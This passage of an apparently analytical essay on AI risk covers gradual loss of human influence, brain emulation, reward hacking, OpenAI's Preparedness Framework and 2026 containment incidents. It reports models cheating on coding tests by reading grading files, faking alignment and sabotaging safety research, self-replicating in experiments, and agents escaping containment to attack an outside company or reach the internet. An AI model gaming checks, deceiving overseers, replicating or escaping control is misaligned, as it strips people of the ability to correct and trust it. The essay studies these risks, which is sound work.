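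These are concessions from people who take the concern seriously. No researcher or organisation is known to have said, in a dated statement, that they dropped the concern because they expected a fast takeoff. The closest example is Cotton-Barratt and Ord's general advice to aim technical work at fast takeoffs, where fewer others would have time to help.

In August 2025, Davidson recommended putting off work on the problem because the process is slow. He argued that people will understand it better once it is under way and will be able to use powerful AI against it. If it threatened everybody, everybody would have a strong reason to stop it. Part of his argument does depend on speed, because millions of AIs could be working on alignment at more than a hundred times human speed while human influence drifts away over several years. He expected them either to make AI steadily better aligned or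 to turn out to be sabotaging the work, in which case the danger is an ordinary AI takeover. But he allowed that AI might stay slightly misaligned for a long time, and thought the concern was most useful in that case.

A gradual process does not have to take decades. In the example of the two groups, B's decline depends on how many times the economy doubles. Fourteen doublings would take more than three centuries if the economy grew by 3% a year, 14 years if it doubled every year, and 14 months if it doubled every month. Faster growth would therefore speed up the loss of influence, as long as AI was in wide use while the growth happened.

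In Critch's fictional account of a fast loss of human influence, a company releases automated bargaining software on day 1, and by day 150 the resulting organisations do business with almost every major company. They win over the public with free houses, and early in the second year they begin to cover the Earth with factories. Critch wrote that it makes no difference how or when banks and governments fall behind, as long as they eventually do.

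Other arguments concern failures that would take longer to develop. *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* predicts trouble because digital minds are easy to copy and modify, and a single expansionist line of them would be enough to start using up the solar system's resources. A fast takeoff could make this happen sooner, but AI would already be far beyond human control by then.

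This failure therefore depends on organisations adopting AI faster than other institutions can adapt. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, sees signs of this in the United States. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak (2026) writes that Congress and the courts have been much slower than the executive branch to adapt to AI, so they may fail to check a government that acts at AI speed. He is more hopeful about economic harm, because he thinks voters would force a democratic government to deal with it. That hope depends on democracy continuing to work, which is in doubt by the fourth step.

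### Jobs and advice

The second step, in which AI replaces people, is the easiest to check. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, 2026) reports on a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend predicted. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the gap came from companies hiring fewer people. The study lists AI only as a possible cause, and AI is unlikely to explain the early part of the fall, which began a month after GPT-4's release, when few companies could have automated much.

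Layoff figures suggest a milder effect. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, 2026) reports that companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Goldman Sachs also estimated that data centres had created 319,000 construction jobs above trend. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, 2026). This is far from the sustained mass unemployment that Kulveit and colleagues have in mind, but a fall in hiring could hide the beginning of it, because layoff figures don't count people who never get a first job.

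People are also starting to rely on AI in politics. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports that, before the 2026 American midterm elections, 21% of adults had used AI or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots in which 14% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. Such errors could mislead voters, as errors in a newspaper could. They would be a sign of lost influence only if voters had no other way to get the information, or if the errors consistently favoured the companies that make the chatbots.

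Delegation has gone furthest inside AI companies such as OpenAI, whose research staff already rely heavily on AI agents. People still set the goals, so they mostly delegate labour. This matters because even a fast takeoff would probably begin in such a company, and its staff might stop understanding their own research well before anyone outside noticed a change.

Ordinary automation, in which machines take over some work while people keep control of the institutions, would also produce almost all of this. Distinguishing it from a gradual loss of human influence would require evidence about what happens when people try to reverse a change.

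| What to look at | Ordinary automation | Loss of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring for work that AI can do | Falls | Falls |
| Use of AI for advice | Rises | Rises |
| Wages fall as a share of income | Voters obtain new taxes or benefits | Voters want them but cannot get them |
| Leaders disagree with an AI's decision | They overrule it at a tolerable cost | They have the authority but can't afford to use it |
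| A country restricts AI | The restriction lasts if it is popular | Competition forces the country to drop it |

Nearly all the data are in the first two rows, which can't be used to distinguish between the theories. On the third and fifth rows, Barak notes that fear or dislike of AI unites American voters of both parties, which is what early resistance should look like. It is still unclear whether such resistance can change how companies and governments use AI. Good evidence on the fourth row would have to come from inside organisations, such as records of how often managers overrule an AI and what they lose by doing so. Duvenaud has pointed to plans for an index of how much control people are losing, which would help if it measured that loss and not just how widely people use AI.

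### The dispute over handing over decisions

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should ever deliberately give up control to AI. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

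*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is clear for a car but harder to apply to governing, much of which consists of tasks. An AI might draft a bill, estimate its cost, summarise the objections and later decide individual cases under the new law. A minister could approve each use separately and end up with very little left to decide. Kulveit and colleagues describe this process, which doesn't require anybody to favour AI rule.

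Handing over decisions is not always a loss. Davidson argued that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand control to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. A patient who lets a better surgeon operate has not lost influence in any way that matters, but the patient can choose another surgeon next time. It is therefore more useful to ask whether people can take back a decision they have delegated, and whether they would still know enough to make it themselves. Participants in the public dispute hardly discussed this. They were giving opinions about the future, so the dispute is also little evidence of how much power anybody has actually handed over.

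### Who had good reason to discount it

Technical researchers who expect a takeoff within months have the best case for giving less weight to gradual loss of human influence. If they are right, a misaligned AI could take over before companies and governments had changed very much, and their skills are more useful against that danger. But the concern deserves some weight even from them. Someone who puts the probability of such a takeoff at 80% still leaves a 20% chance of slower development, and the world may also survive a fast takeoff and then face the same pressures while growth is much faster.

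The discount is harder to justify for economists, lawyers and people who work on government policy, because they are better placed to work on institutions than on the internal workings of AI, and others may not do that work for them. One of Kulveit's co-authors spent two years asking people at the major AI companies what a good future after human-level AI would look like, and found that almost none had thought about it in any depth. Companies have commercial reasons to make AI obey its users, but little reason to preserve the bargaining power of people they no longer employ, and they can easily leave slow harms out of their safety frameworks.

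Davidson's advice to wait is reasonable for detailed remedies, since nobody yet knows which institutions will come under most pressure. It is a much weaker reason to delay measurement or laws that keep important decisions reversible. Waiting is safe only if people can still act once the problem is obvious, and they may lose that ability while they wait. Barak raises a related doubt about pausing AI to let society adapt. Governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change, and he thinks the risks of AI may resemble climate change, "diffuse, politically contested, and gradual until it is not".

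## AI built differently from today's language models

Most of the concerns so far could arise in AI built by present methods. Others would arise only if the *paradigm*, the dominant way of building AI, changed. In the present paradigm, large neural networks learn first from human data and then by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that makes a system more likely to repeat actions that earned it a reward.

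### DeepMind's assumption that present methods will continue

In Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, Shah and colleagues assume that the current paradigm will continue for the foreseeable future. They define this paradigm broadly, as one in which developers keep adding computing power and data, AI systems use these to learn and to search for answers, and better algorithms make the process more efficient. The assumption could fail if progress stalls before AI becomes dangerous, or if a new paradigm replaces the present one.

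Shah and colleagues think progress is unlikely to stall before 2030 because the inputs that drove it can probably keep growing. The computing power used in the largest training runs had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and the amount a language model needed to reach a given performance had halved roughly every eight months. Five more years of both trends would multiply computing power by about 1,000 and efficiency by about 180. One study they cite found that electricity, chips and data would probably be sufficient for a training run in 2030 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's.

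Shah and colleagues also doubt that a rival paradigm will take over soon. Companies have spent heavily on chips and data centres that suit present methods, and universities have trained a workforce to use them. As long as those methods keep working, investors have little reason to pay for a slower and riskier alternative. Shah and colleagues knew of no alternative that came close to competing. They concede that rising training costs could make a cheaper design attractive, and that science has gone through many paradigm shifts.

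The two ways of being wrong have very different consequences. If progress stalls, much of DeepMind's safety research becomes less relevant, but so does the danger it addresses. If a new paradigm takes over, Shah and colleagues admit that many of their plans "will no longer be appropriate". For example, they put off work on goals that drift during use partly because today's models learn only weakly from experience after training. That reason would not apply to an AI that kept learning as people do. In planning defences against misuse, they also assume that dangerous abilities will appear first in models from a few central developers, which might not be true of a design that is cheap to copy.

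The definition of the current paradigm is broad enough that AI development could stay within it while the danger changed. A model trained mostly to imitate human text and one trained mostly to maximize rewards both fit the definition, but they are likely to fail in different ways.

### Emulating a brain

*Whole brain emulation* means running a copy of a brain on a computer. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) require an emulation to reproduce a brain's behaviour and, at some chosen level of detail, the internal causes of that behaviour. In their example, a language model trained on somebody's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the real memory or report that there was none.

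In 2014 it was an open question whether brain emulation would arrive before other kinds of human-level AI. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) estimated a significant chance of emulation before 2064, if it was possible. Bostrom considered emulation a serious route to superintelligence. As *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* summarises his view, a very close copy of a brain would be an emulation, but an AI based on only a few insights from the brain might be very unlike a human.

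This distinction made it harder to decide whether to encourage emulation research. An emulation would start with human motives, and people would know roughly what it could do. But Bostrom saw two problems. Emulations might go on to build a superintelligent AI of another kind, so humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions. The neuroscience needed for emulation might also let somebody build brain-inspired AI first, with a brain's abilities but without human motives.

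The second problem could make emulation research do more harm than good, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose building AI directly carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. If emulations come first, creating them carries a 10% risk, and the later move to AI carries a 25% risk because the emulations help make it safe. The chance of surviving both steps is 0.9 × 0.75, or about 68%, compared with 60% for building AI directly. Now suppose half of all attempts at emulation end in brain-inspired AI with a 60% risk. The average chance of survival falls to about 54%, which is lower than the chance if AI is built directly.

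Cotton-Barratt and Ord, by contrast, saw a possible advantage in brain-inspired AI, because it might make a fast takeoff less likely. So in 2014, whether this research looked helpful or harmful could depend on what people expected about takeoff.

The question became less urgent because language models advanced much faster than neuroscience. In DeepMind's plan of April 2025, the clearest dated statement from a major developer, Shah and colleagues named mind uploading as an alternative paradigm and said they saw no alternative close to competitive. Bostrom, Cotton-Barratt and Ord are not known to have dropped the concern.

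### Brain emulation in 2026

Neuroscience has advanced a lot since 2014, but from a very low starting point. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the amount of data researchers can record from living brains has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. The cost of tracing one neuron's connections has fallen from about $16,500 for a roundworm to about $100 for a young zebrafish. At $100 each, tracing the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to pick out every signal. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation.

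The largest complete brain map is of a male fruit fly and covers its brain and nerve cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced it in September 2026, and within days people were posting videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explained that nobody had uploaded a fly. A wiring map gives the number of connections between neurons, but not the connections' exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of each cell. The developer of the game-playing fly said it had learned one music track and could not play others.

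Eon Systems had caused similar excitement in March. According to Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation, the company's chief executive seemed to confirm on social media that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The model has about 140,000 simplified neurons and largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. The team set by hand how strongly the brain's signals affect the body, and a separate program trained to imitate real flies controls the walking.

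*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* quotes a rough forecast for larger brains from Max Schons, a co-author of the 2025 report. If researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He warns that costs could easily be ten times higher and that the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer.

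Very capable AI could speed this up but could not skip the laboratory work. The same 2026 essay estimates that even with such AI, researchers would need 3–12 months to learn the rules by which neurons change, 2–4 months to test the method on mice and 2–4 months to scan a human brain. Mistakes in those rules could be serious, because even small chemical changes from drugs or lack of sleep noticeably affect how people think. A slightly inaccurate emulation might behave like someone who is permanently drunk.

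Emulations would also be expensive to run. The essay's central estimate is that an emulation would need 20,000 high-end AI chips and cost $40,000 an hour, while running at one to five times human speed. That is 40 to 200 times what a senior professional costs for the same amount of thinking. An AI good enough to help build emulations could probably do most work far more cheaply than emulations could.

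Emulation is therefore the best example so far of a concern that people were right to set aside. The forecast would change if governments halted other AI development for many years, which the essay considers the most favourable case for emulation. The essay gives about a 1% chance of a world that both agrees on such a halt and has a real use for emulations, and it estimates that spending $100 million now would bring emulation forward by less than two weeks. Anyone who waits should also get plenty of warning, because a working mouse emulation would almost certainly have to come first.

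This doesn't show that brain-*inspired* AI is far off, because the costs of scanning and tracing come from copying one particular brain. Someone who only wants to know how brains learn can do without most of the detail that a copy requires.

### Agents that learn from reward

In the mid-2010s, many researchers expected advanced AI to come from reinforcement learning, often starting with no human examples. Their main worry was *reward hacking*, in which a system raises its measured reward while doing worse at what its designers wanted. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players did.

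An AI that steers a boat in circles to collect points in a game is harmless, but a powerful agent with the same fault might deceive people or seize control of whatever produces its reward. It would also have no particular reason to share human values, since it would have learned only what scores points.

Language models made this picture look dated. They first learn to predict human writing, so they pick up human concepts and habits before they are trained with rewards. Forethought suggested in January 2026 that the current paradigm might therefore be unusually safe. It contrasted a language model, which already understands human values well, with an AI that learns from scratch to win a strategy game such as StarCraft. It treated this as one reason to expect less risk of AI takeover if AI arrives soon. No researcher or company is known to have made a dated statement that it stopped work on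 reward hacking for this reason.

Reward had already become much more important by then. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) attributes the recent progress of reasoning models to reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer and gives the reward. This works well for mathematics and code, where a program can test the result. But the model learns to produce answers the checker accepts, which may include answers its designers would reject. In experiments with small models, training with one overly lenient checker led to answers of lower true quality than training with an exact checker, in every repeat.

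*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that models take shortcuts because, when only the final answer counts, guessing and checking earns more than giving up on a problem they cannot solve. If a shortcut passes 20% of the time, it earns an average of 0.2 points, while admitting failure earns nothing. If a second checker catches half of all shortcuts and cancels their reward, the average is still 0.1. The shortcut becomes worse than admitting failure only if the model also loses more than 0.2 points each time it is caught. Developers would therefore have to judge how the model reached its answer, which is much harder to automate than checking the answer.

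### How often current models cheat

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, measured this kind of cheating in 89 realistic coding tasks. They gave each task an extra folder containing the correct solution and the grading tests, as though somebody had left them there by accident. Software recorded every time a model opened these files, so nobody had to judge afterwards whether it had cheated. Five leading models tried each task under five different sets of instructions. For two of these models, the table gives the share of tasks on which each used the folder.

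| Instruction to the model | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 34.5% | 47.7% |
| Avoid any unintended way of solving the task | 15.9% | 59.8% |
| Do not read this folder | 0% | 16.3% |

The second row is the most realistic case, because developers can tell a model not to cheat but cannot list every way to cheat. The models cheated more often on harder tasks. Another model, GLM-5.2, ran programs from the folder after being told not to read its contents, reasoning that the instruction might not cover running them.

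The figures in the first row need some care because a note in the folder described the files but did not forbid anyone to open them, so a model might reasonably have thought it could. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told its user that it had read the grading file and offered to start again without it. Rates also depend heavily on the test. Four of the five models cheated on 78–100% of the tasks in another benchmark, where the tests contradicted the instructions, but on at most 2% in a third. These numbers can show that reward hacking is common, but they don't measure how common it is in ordinary use.

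### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

A 2025 Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, suggests that the effects of learning to cheat can go well beyond cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues took a model that had only learned to predict text and gave it information about ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on a selection of Anthropic's real coding tasks, and it learned to cheat. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the next step as testing the model on unrelated behaviour.

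Particle.news' *Anthropic Study Ties ‘Reward Hacking’ to Broad Misalignment* describes a model trained to do nothing worse than cheat at programming, yet it pretended to share its developers' aims in 50% of its responses on one test and sabotaged safety research in 12% of attempts on another. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in conversation, but not when it worked as an agent.

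When the researchers changed one line of the training instructions to tell the model that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, it still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. A likely explanation is that in human writing, people who cheat are often dishonest in other ways too, so rewarding a model for forbidden cheating may teach it to act like that sort of character. Cheating with permission doesn't imply the same dishonesty.

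If so, learning from human text protects a model in some ways, but it also gives the model associations through which a narrow fault can spread. A program trained only on a boat-racing game would lack these associations. Learning from text also allows a simple remedy that would make no sense for such a program, since one sentence of explanation changed what the model learned. The study's main weakness is that the researchers gave the model the knowledge of how to cheat, so it is better evidence of what can follow from reward hacking than of how often this happens by accident.

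Anthropic later trained a version of its Opus model to hack rewards and placed it in simulations of recent cases in which AI systems had attacked outside computers without permission. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* reports that this model joined the attacks in every simulation, while the version from before that training never did. Ordinary tests of the reward-hacking model's behaviour showed little sign of a problem.

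Developers cannot simply stop using rewards, because rewards produce much of the ability they want. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) tested this with arithmetic puzzles in which a model could cheat by editing the file that graded it. Models that learned only from worked examples rarely cheated, but they hardly got better at the puzzles. Models rewarded both for correct answers and for resembling the examples did almost as well as models trained with a perfect grader. They cheated very little, even though a tenth of the examples contained cheating. These results may not carry over to work that takes days, and Anthropic has said that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models become more advanced.

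Here the forecast that language models would prevail was right, and nobody built general AI by training an agent from scratch on games. The reassurance still failed, because developers then added large amounts of reinforcement learning to language models, which brought back the old fault. Nothing similar has happened with brain emulation, because no part of today's AI depends on copying a brain. Before setting aside a concern about a rival design, researchers should therefore check which ingredient of that design causes the harm and whether developers could add it to existing AI.

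### Byrnes's bet on brain-like AI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks most others in his field are preparing for the wrong kind of AI. In *Foom & Doom*, a two-part essay from June 2025, he argued that language models will not become the AI that could take over the world. He expects such an AI to learn by a method similar to the human brain's, which nobody has yet worked out.

Byrnes's main evidence is that humans invented language, science and industry without an earlier civilisation's examples to imitate. Language models get most of their ability from the record of what humans already worked out. Byrnes concludes that there must be a fairly simple and much more powerful way to learn, because brains learn with little energy and far less data than language models use.

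Byrnes expects this to bring back several older concerns at once. Once somebody finds the method, a small team might need only modest computing power and little further research to go from an unimpressive prototype to superintelligence. That would be a sudden takeoff, possibly with one project far ahead. The AI would also get its motives mainly from rewards, without the human habits that language models absorb from text. Byrnes thinks it would be ruthless by default. He thinks most people aren't ruthless because they have inborn social drives, such as compassion and the wish for others' approval. In much of his research, he tries to work out how the brain produces these drives, so that designers could build something similar into an AI. He supports mapping the brain's wiring for the same reason, although he has no plan to emulate anyone's brain.

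Critics of this position can argue, as Shah and colleagues do, that present methods have the money, the trained people and a long record of success. Language models have also become much stronger since Byrnes wrote, and they have produced mathematical results that go beyond the human record, which weakens his claim that they mainly repeat what people have worked out. He could answer that mathematics is unusually easy to check automatically, and that a model that finds a proof may still be unable to learn a new job over several years as a person does. That answer is reasonable, but it applies to fewer tasks each time language models succeed at a new one.

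The main practical reply accepts that he may be right about the eventual paradigm. Language models could become good enough at research to discover the brain-like method themselves. AI systems would then do most of the work of making their successors safe, which Shah and colleagues call *bootstrapping*. On this view, the best way to prepare for an unknown design is to make sure the AI that invents it can be trusted. But bootstrapping requires an aligned AI. Shah and colleagues note that safeguards that only contain a misaligned AI would not be enough, because it could sabotage safety research in ways that are hard to detect. Bootstrapping also comes too late if a human team finds the method first.

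Someone can think Byrnes is probably wrong and still want more people to work on his scenario. Suppose brain-like AI has a 10% chance of arriving first and gets 1% of all safety research. If the stakes and difficulty are equal and returns are logarithmic, an extra year of work on it is worth about 11 times as much as a year on language models (0.10 / 0.01 compared with 0.90 / 0.99). Much of that work may turn out to be irrelevant, since nobody knows what the method will look like, but in this example the extra year would still be worth slightly more than a year on language models if only a tenth of the work stayed useful. Byrnes responds that researchers can already study a working example of the system, the human brain.

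Waiting for clearer evidence is riskier for brain-like AI than for emulation. An emulation project needs thousands of microscopes, years of work and a successful mouse emulation before it can produce a human mind. If Byrnes is right, a brain-like AI might need only one good idea and a few people to develop it, and outsiders might see nothing unusual until it was nearly finished.

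## OpenAI's 2025 rule for which dangers to track

OpenAI has published a rule for deciding which dangers it will prepare for most carefully, so its choices are easier to check than those of researchers who never said why they changed direction. The rule is in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, which covers AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI *tracks* a capability if the danger from it meets five criteria:

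1. *Plausible*: there is an identifiable chain of causes by which the capability could lead to severe harm.
2. *Measurable*: OpenAI has tests, or can build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe*: the harm could be death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. *Net new*: nobody could have caused the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
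5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable "due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate".

OpenAI drew partly on a similar framework from Meta. Three capabilities met the criteria: cyberattacks, AI self-improvement, and helping to make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI set two thresholds for each. A model that reaches the *High* threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches *Critical* also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

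Five other capabilities became *research categories*: acting alone over long periods, deliberately underperforming in tests, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and helping with nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI promised to study these dangers and develop ways to measure them, but it set no thresholds that would stop a release. Some can still affect a release indirectly. For example, if OpenAI finds that a model rated High in cybersecurity can also undermine safeguards, the company has to show that its safeguards would still work.

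### The assumption about how harm arrives

The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable excludes many harms that build up slowly. Suppose a capability does $30 billion of damage a year, and a new law could end the damage in the third year. Without the law, the total would reach $300 billion after ten years, which is severe by OpenAI's definition. But OpenAI would not track the capability, because the harm is gradual and can feasibly be remedied.

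This is reasonable if somebody does pass the law. But the criterion depends only on whether a remedy is feasible, even if nobody is likely to use it. It therefore assumes that slow harm leaves enough time to correct it and that institutions will use that time.

The criteria are also pass-or-fail tests, unlike a ranking that multiplies probability by the good that work can do. A sudden $300 billion disaster with a 1% probability has an expected loss of $3 billion, while a slow harm of the same size with a 50% probability has an expected loss of $150 billion. The rule would track only the sudden one, even though remedies would have to prevent 98% of the slow harm before the two expected losses were equal. OpenAI could answer that a company should concentrate on what it can prevent by testing and protecting its own models, and leave slower harms to governments. That division of labour is sensible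 only if governments act on those harms.

Slow harm can meet this criterion if it is irreversible. OpenAI applied the criterion generously to AI self-improvement, which it tracks because the danger is "potentially irremediable". A gradual loss of human influence might also qualify, since people may be unable to undo it once it is complete. But it would probably fail the measurability criterion, because tests of one model before release reveal little about how companies and governments will change over ten years.

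### Why persuasion left the framework

The framework's first version, from December 2023, tracked persuasion. Its Critical level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion in 2024. Under that version, OpenAI could not release a model rated High after safeguards. Version 2 stopped tracking persuasion and did not make it a research category.

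OpenAI chose not to track persuasion because it did not fit the criteria, in particular the definition of severe harm, and because many of the problems it causes need solutions at the level of society. OpenAI did not explain which of the other criteria persuasion failed, so it is unclear whether the requirement of immediate or irreversible harm was decisive. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. It also supported laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated content.

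Critics objected within days. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had founded an organisation to detect political deepfakes, told Fortune that the change looked like a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. In the same report, Courtney Radsch, a technology and media scholar, warned of the risks to children, people who know little about AI and people under authoritarian governments. Altman had predicted in October 2023 that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it had superhuman general intelligence.

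Google DeepMind had much the same evidence about persuasion but made the opposite choice in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to the most serious dangers covered by its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold concerns models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. DeepMind explicitly included changes that happen over the course of a person's interactions with a model.

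### What persuasion experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science* in December 2025, reported the largest experiments, which appeared after OpenAI's decision. It tested how well 19 language models could change the views of almost 77,000 people in Britain on 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual had a much smaller effect. When the researchers combined the most effective methods, a conversation moved opinion by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who had disagreed at first. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

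People's choice of candidate seems harder to influence. In a study published in *Nature* the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues had models argue for one side in real elections. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the effect on opposition voters was about 10 points.

These results weaken any claim that persuasion cannot be measured. They are weaker evidence about severity, because the participants had agreed to take part and changed their answers to survey questions, not necessarily their votes. The effect on an election would also depend on how many people chatbots reach. As a rough calculation, if chatbots pushed the 21% of American adults who consulted AI about the 2026 midterms, or planned to, all in the same direction, and 3% of them switched sides, about 0.6% of votes would change hands and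 the margin would move by about 1.3 points. The 3% is only a guess. A shift of that size could decide a close election, but somebody would have to control nearly all the chatbots people use.

Hackenburg found that training for persuasion made a small, downloadable model about as persuasive as GPT-4o, which supports OpenAI's second reason. A threshold at one company would not stop a campaign that used such a model, so society would need other defences in any case. But a chatbot that talks to hundreds of millions of people has a reach that a small downloadable model lacks, and only the company that makes it can test it before release.

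Persuasion can also do good. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A limit based only on persuasiveness would block some useful conversations, which is a reason to define the danger as manipulation, as DeepMind did.

As of December 2026, no known case of AI persuasion has caused harm on the scale that OpenAI requires. But the experiments have made the case for adding persuasion as at least a research category stronger than it was in April 2025.

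### Replication becomes a research category

The first version of the framework also tracked "model autonomy". OpenAI split this into three parts in 2025 and kept one of them, self-improvement, as a tracked category. It moved the other two, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, to the research list because its accounts of how they would cause severe harm were not yet mature enough.

*Autonomous replication and adaptation* means an AI can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and obtain the resources to keep going. OpenAI's definition adds that the AI's illegal acts must together cause severe harm, and that it must do all this without using capabilities from the tracked categories. An AI that copied itself by breaking into computers would therefore fall mostly under cybersecurity. This makes the research category narrow, although the danger could be large. The only response OpenAI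 listed for progress in this category was to make it a tracked category.

Measurement was improving at the time. RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups, appeared the same month as OpenAI's new framework. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark devoted to autonomous replication. Its results suggested that models could not yet replicate on their own, but another 2025 study suggested that they could. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed both studies and called the evidence speculative and conflicting, since neither had shown a model sustaining itself without human help against realistic obstacles.

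Newer experiments have gone further. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Palisade Research reported that models broke into test computers and set up working copies of themselves, which then did the same to other computers. GPT-5 never succeeded, but the later GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of attempts, as did a much smaller model that anyone can download.

Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, reported in October that small models might be only months from replicating across cheap household devices. Such a system would spread slowly, taking days to double in number, but it could not be switched off from any central point. If it doubled every three days, one copy could become about a thousand in a month. Stronger models could already complete the whole process in simplified tests. Deccan Chronicle's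 *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that these tests left out some security steps, so real devices should be harder to take over.

Replication now fits two of OpenAI's criteria better than it did in 2025. Researchers can measure it more directly, and a system with no central off switch could be very hard to remove. Its severity is less clear, because a thousand copies of a small model on household devices would not alone kill thousands of people. OpenAI's original decision was defensible on the evidence available in April 2025, but the evidence is now strong enough that the company should explain publicly why replication should stay off the tracked list.

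### Two pauses in 2026

The incidents that forced OpenAI to stop work in 2026 were containment failures. In July, agents in an internal cybersecurity test got past the controls meant to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the agents were running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could test their full abilities, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some training for about two weeks.

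*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then required closer monitoring of its more capable models during reinforcement learning. This monitoring used about 20% extra computing power and was meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity.

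On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, called it the first such case OpenAI had disclosed since announcing the August improvements. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

The incident is relevant to replication because an AI would usually need a way out of its test environment before it could copy itself elsewhere. Internet access alone is not replication, however, and Kahn reports no sign that this model copied itself. The incident also showed that detection alone is not enough to stop a model. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another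 two and a half hours.

OpenAI has since changed how it contains models, announcing in October that frontier models would train without live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to look for weaknesses in the new barriers, and they found some. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out protections for research, use by staff and public release, and requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the training job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

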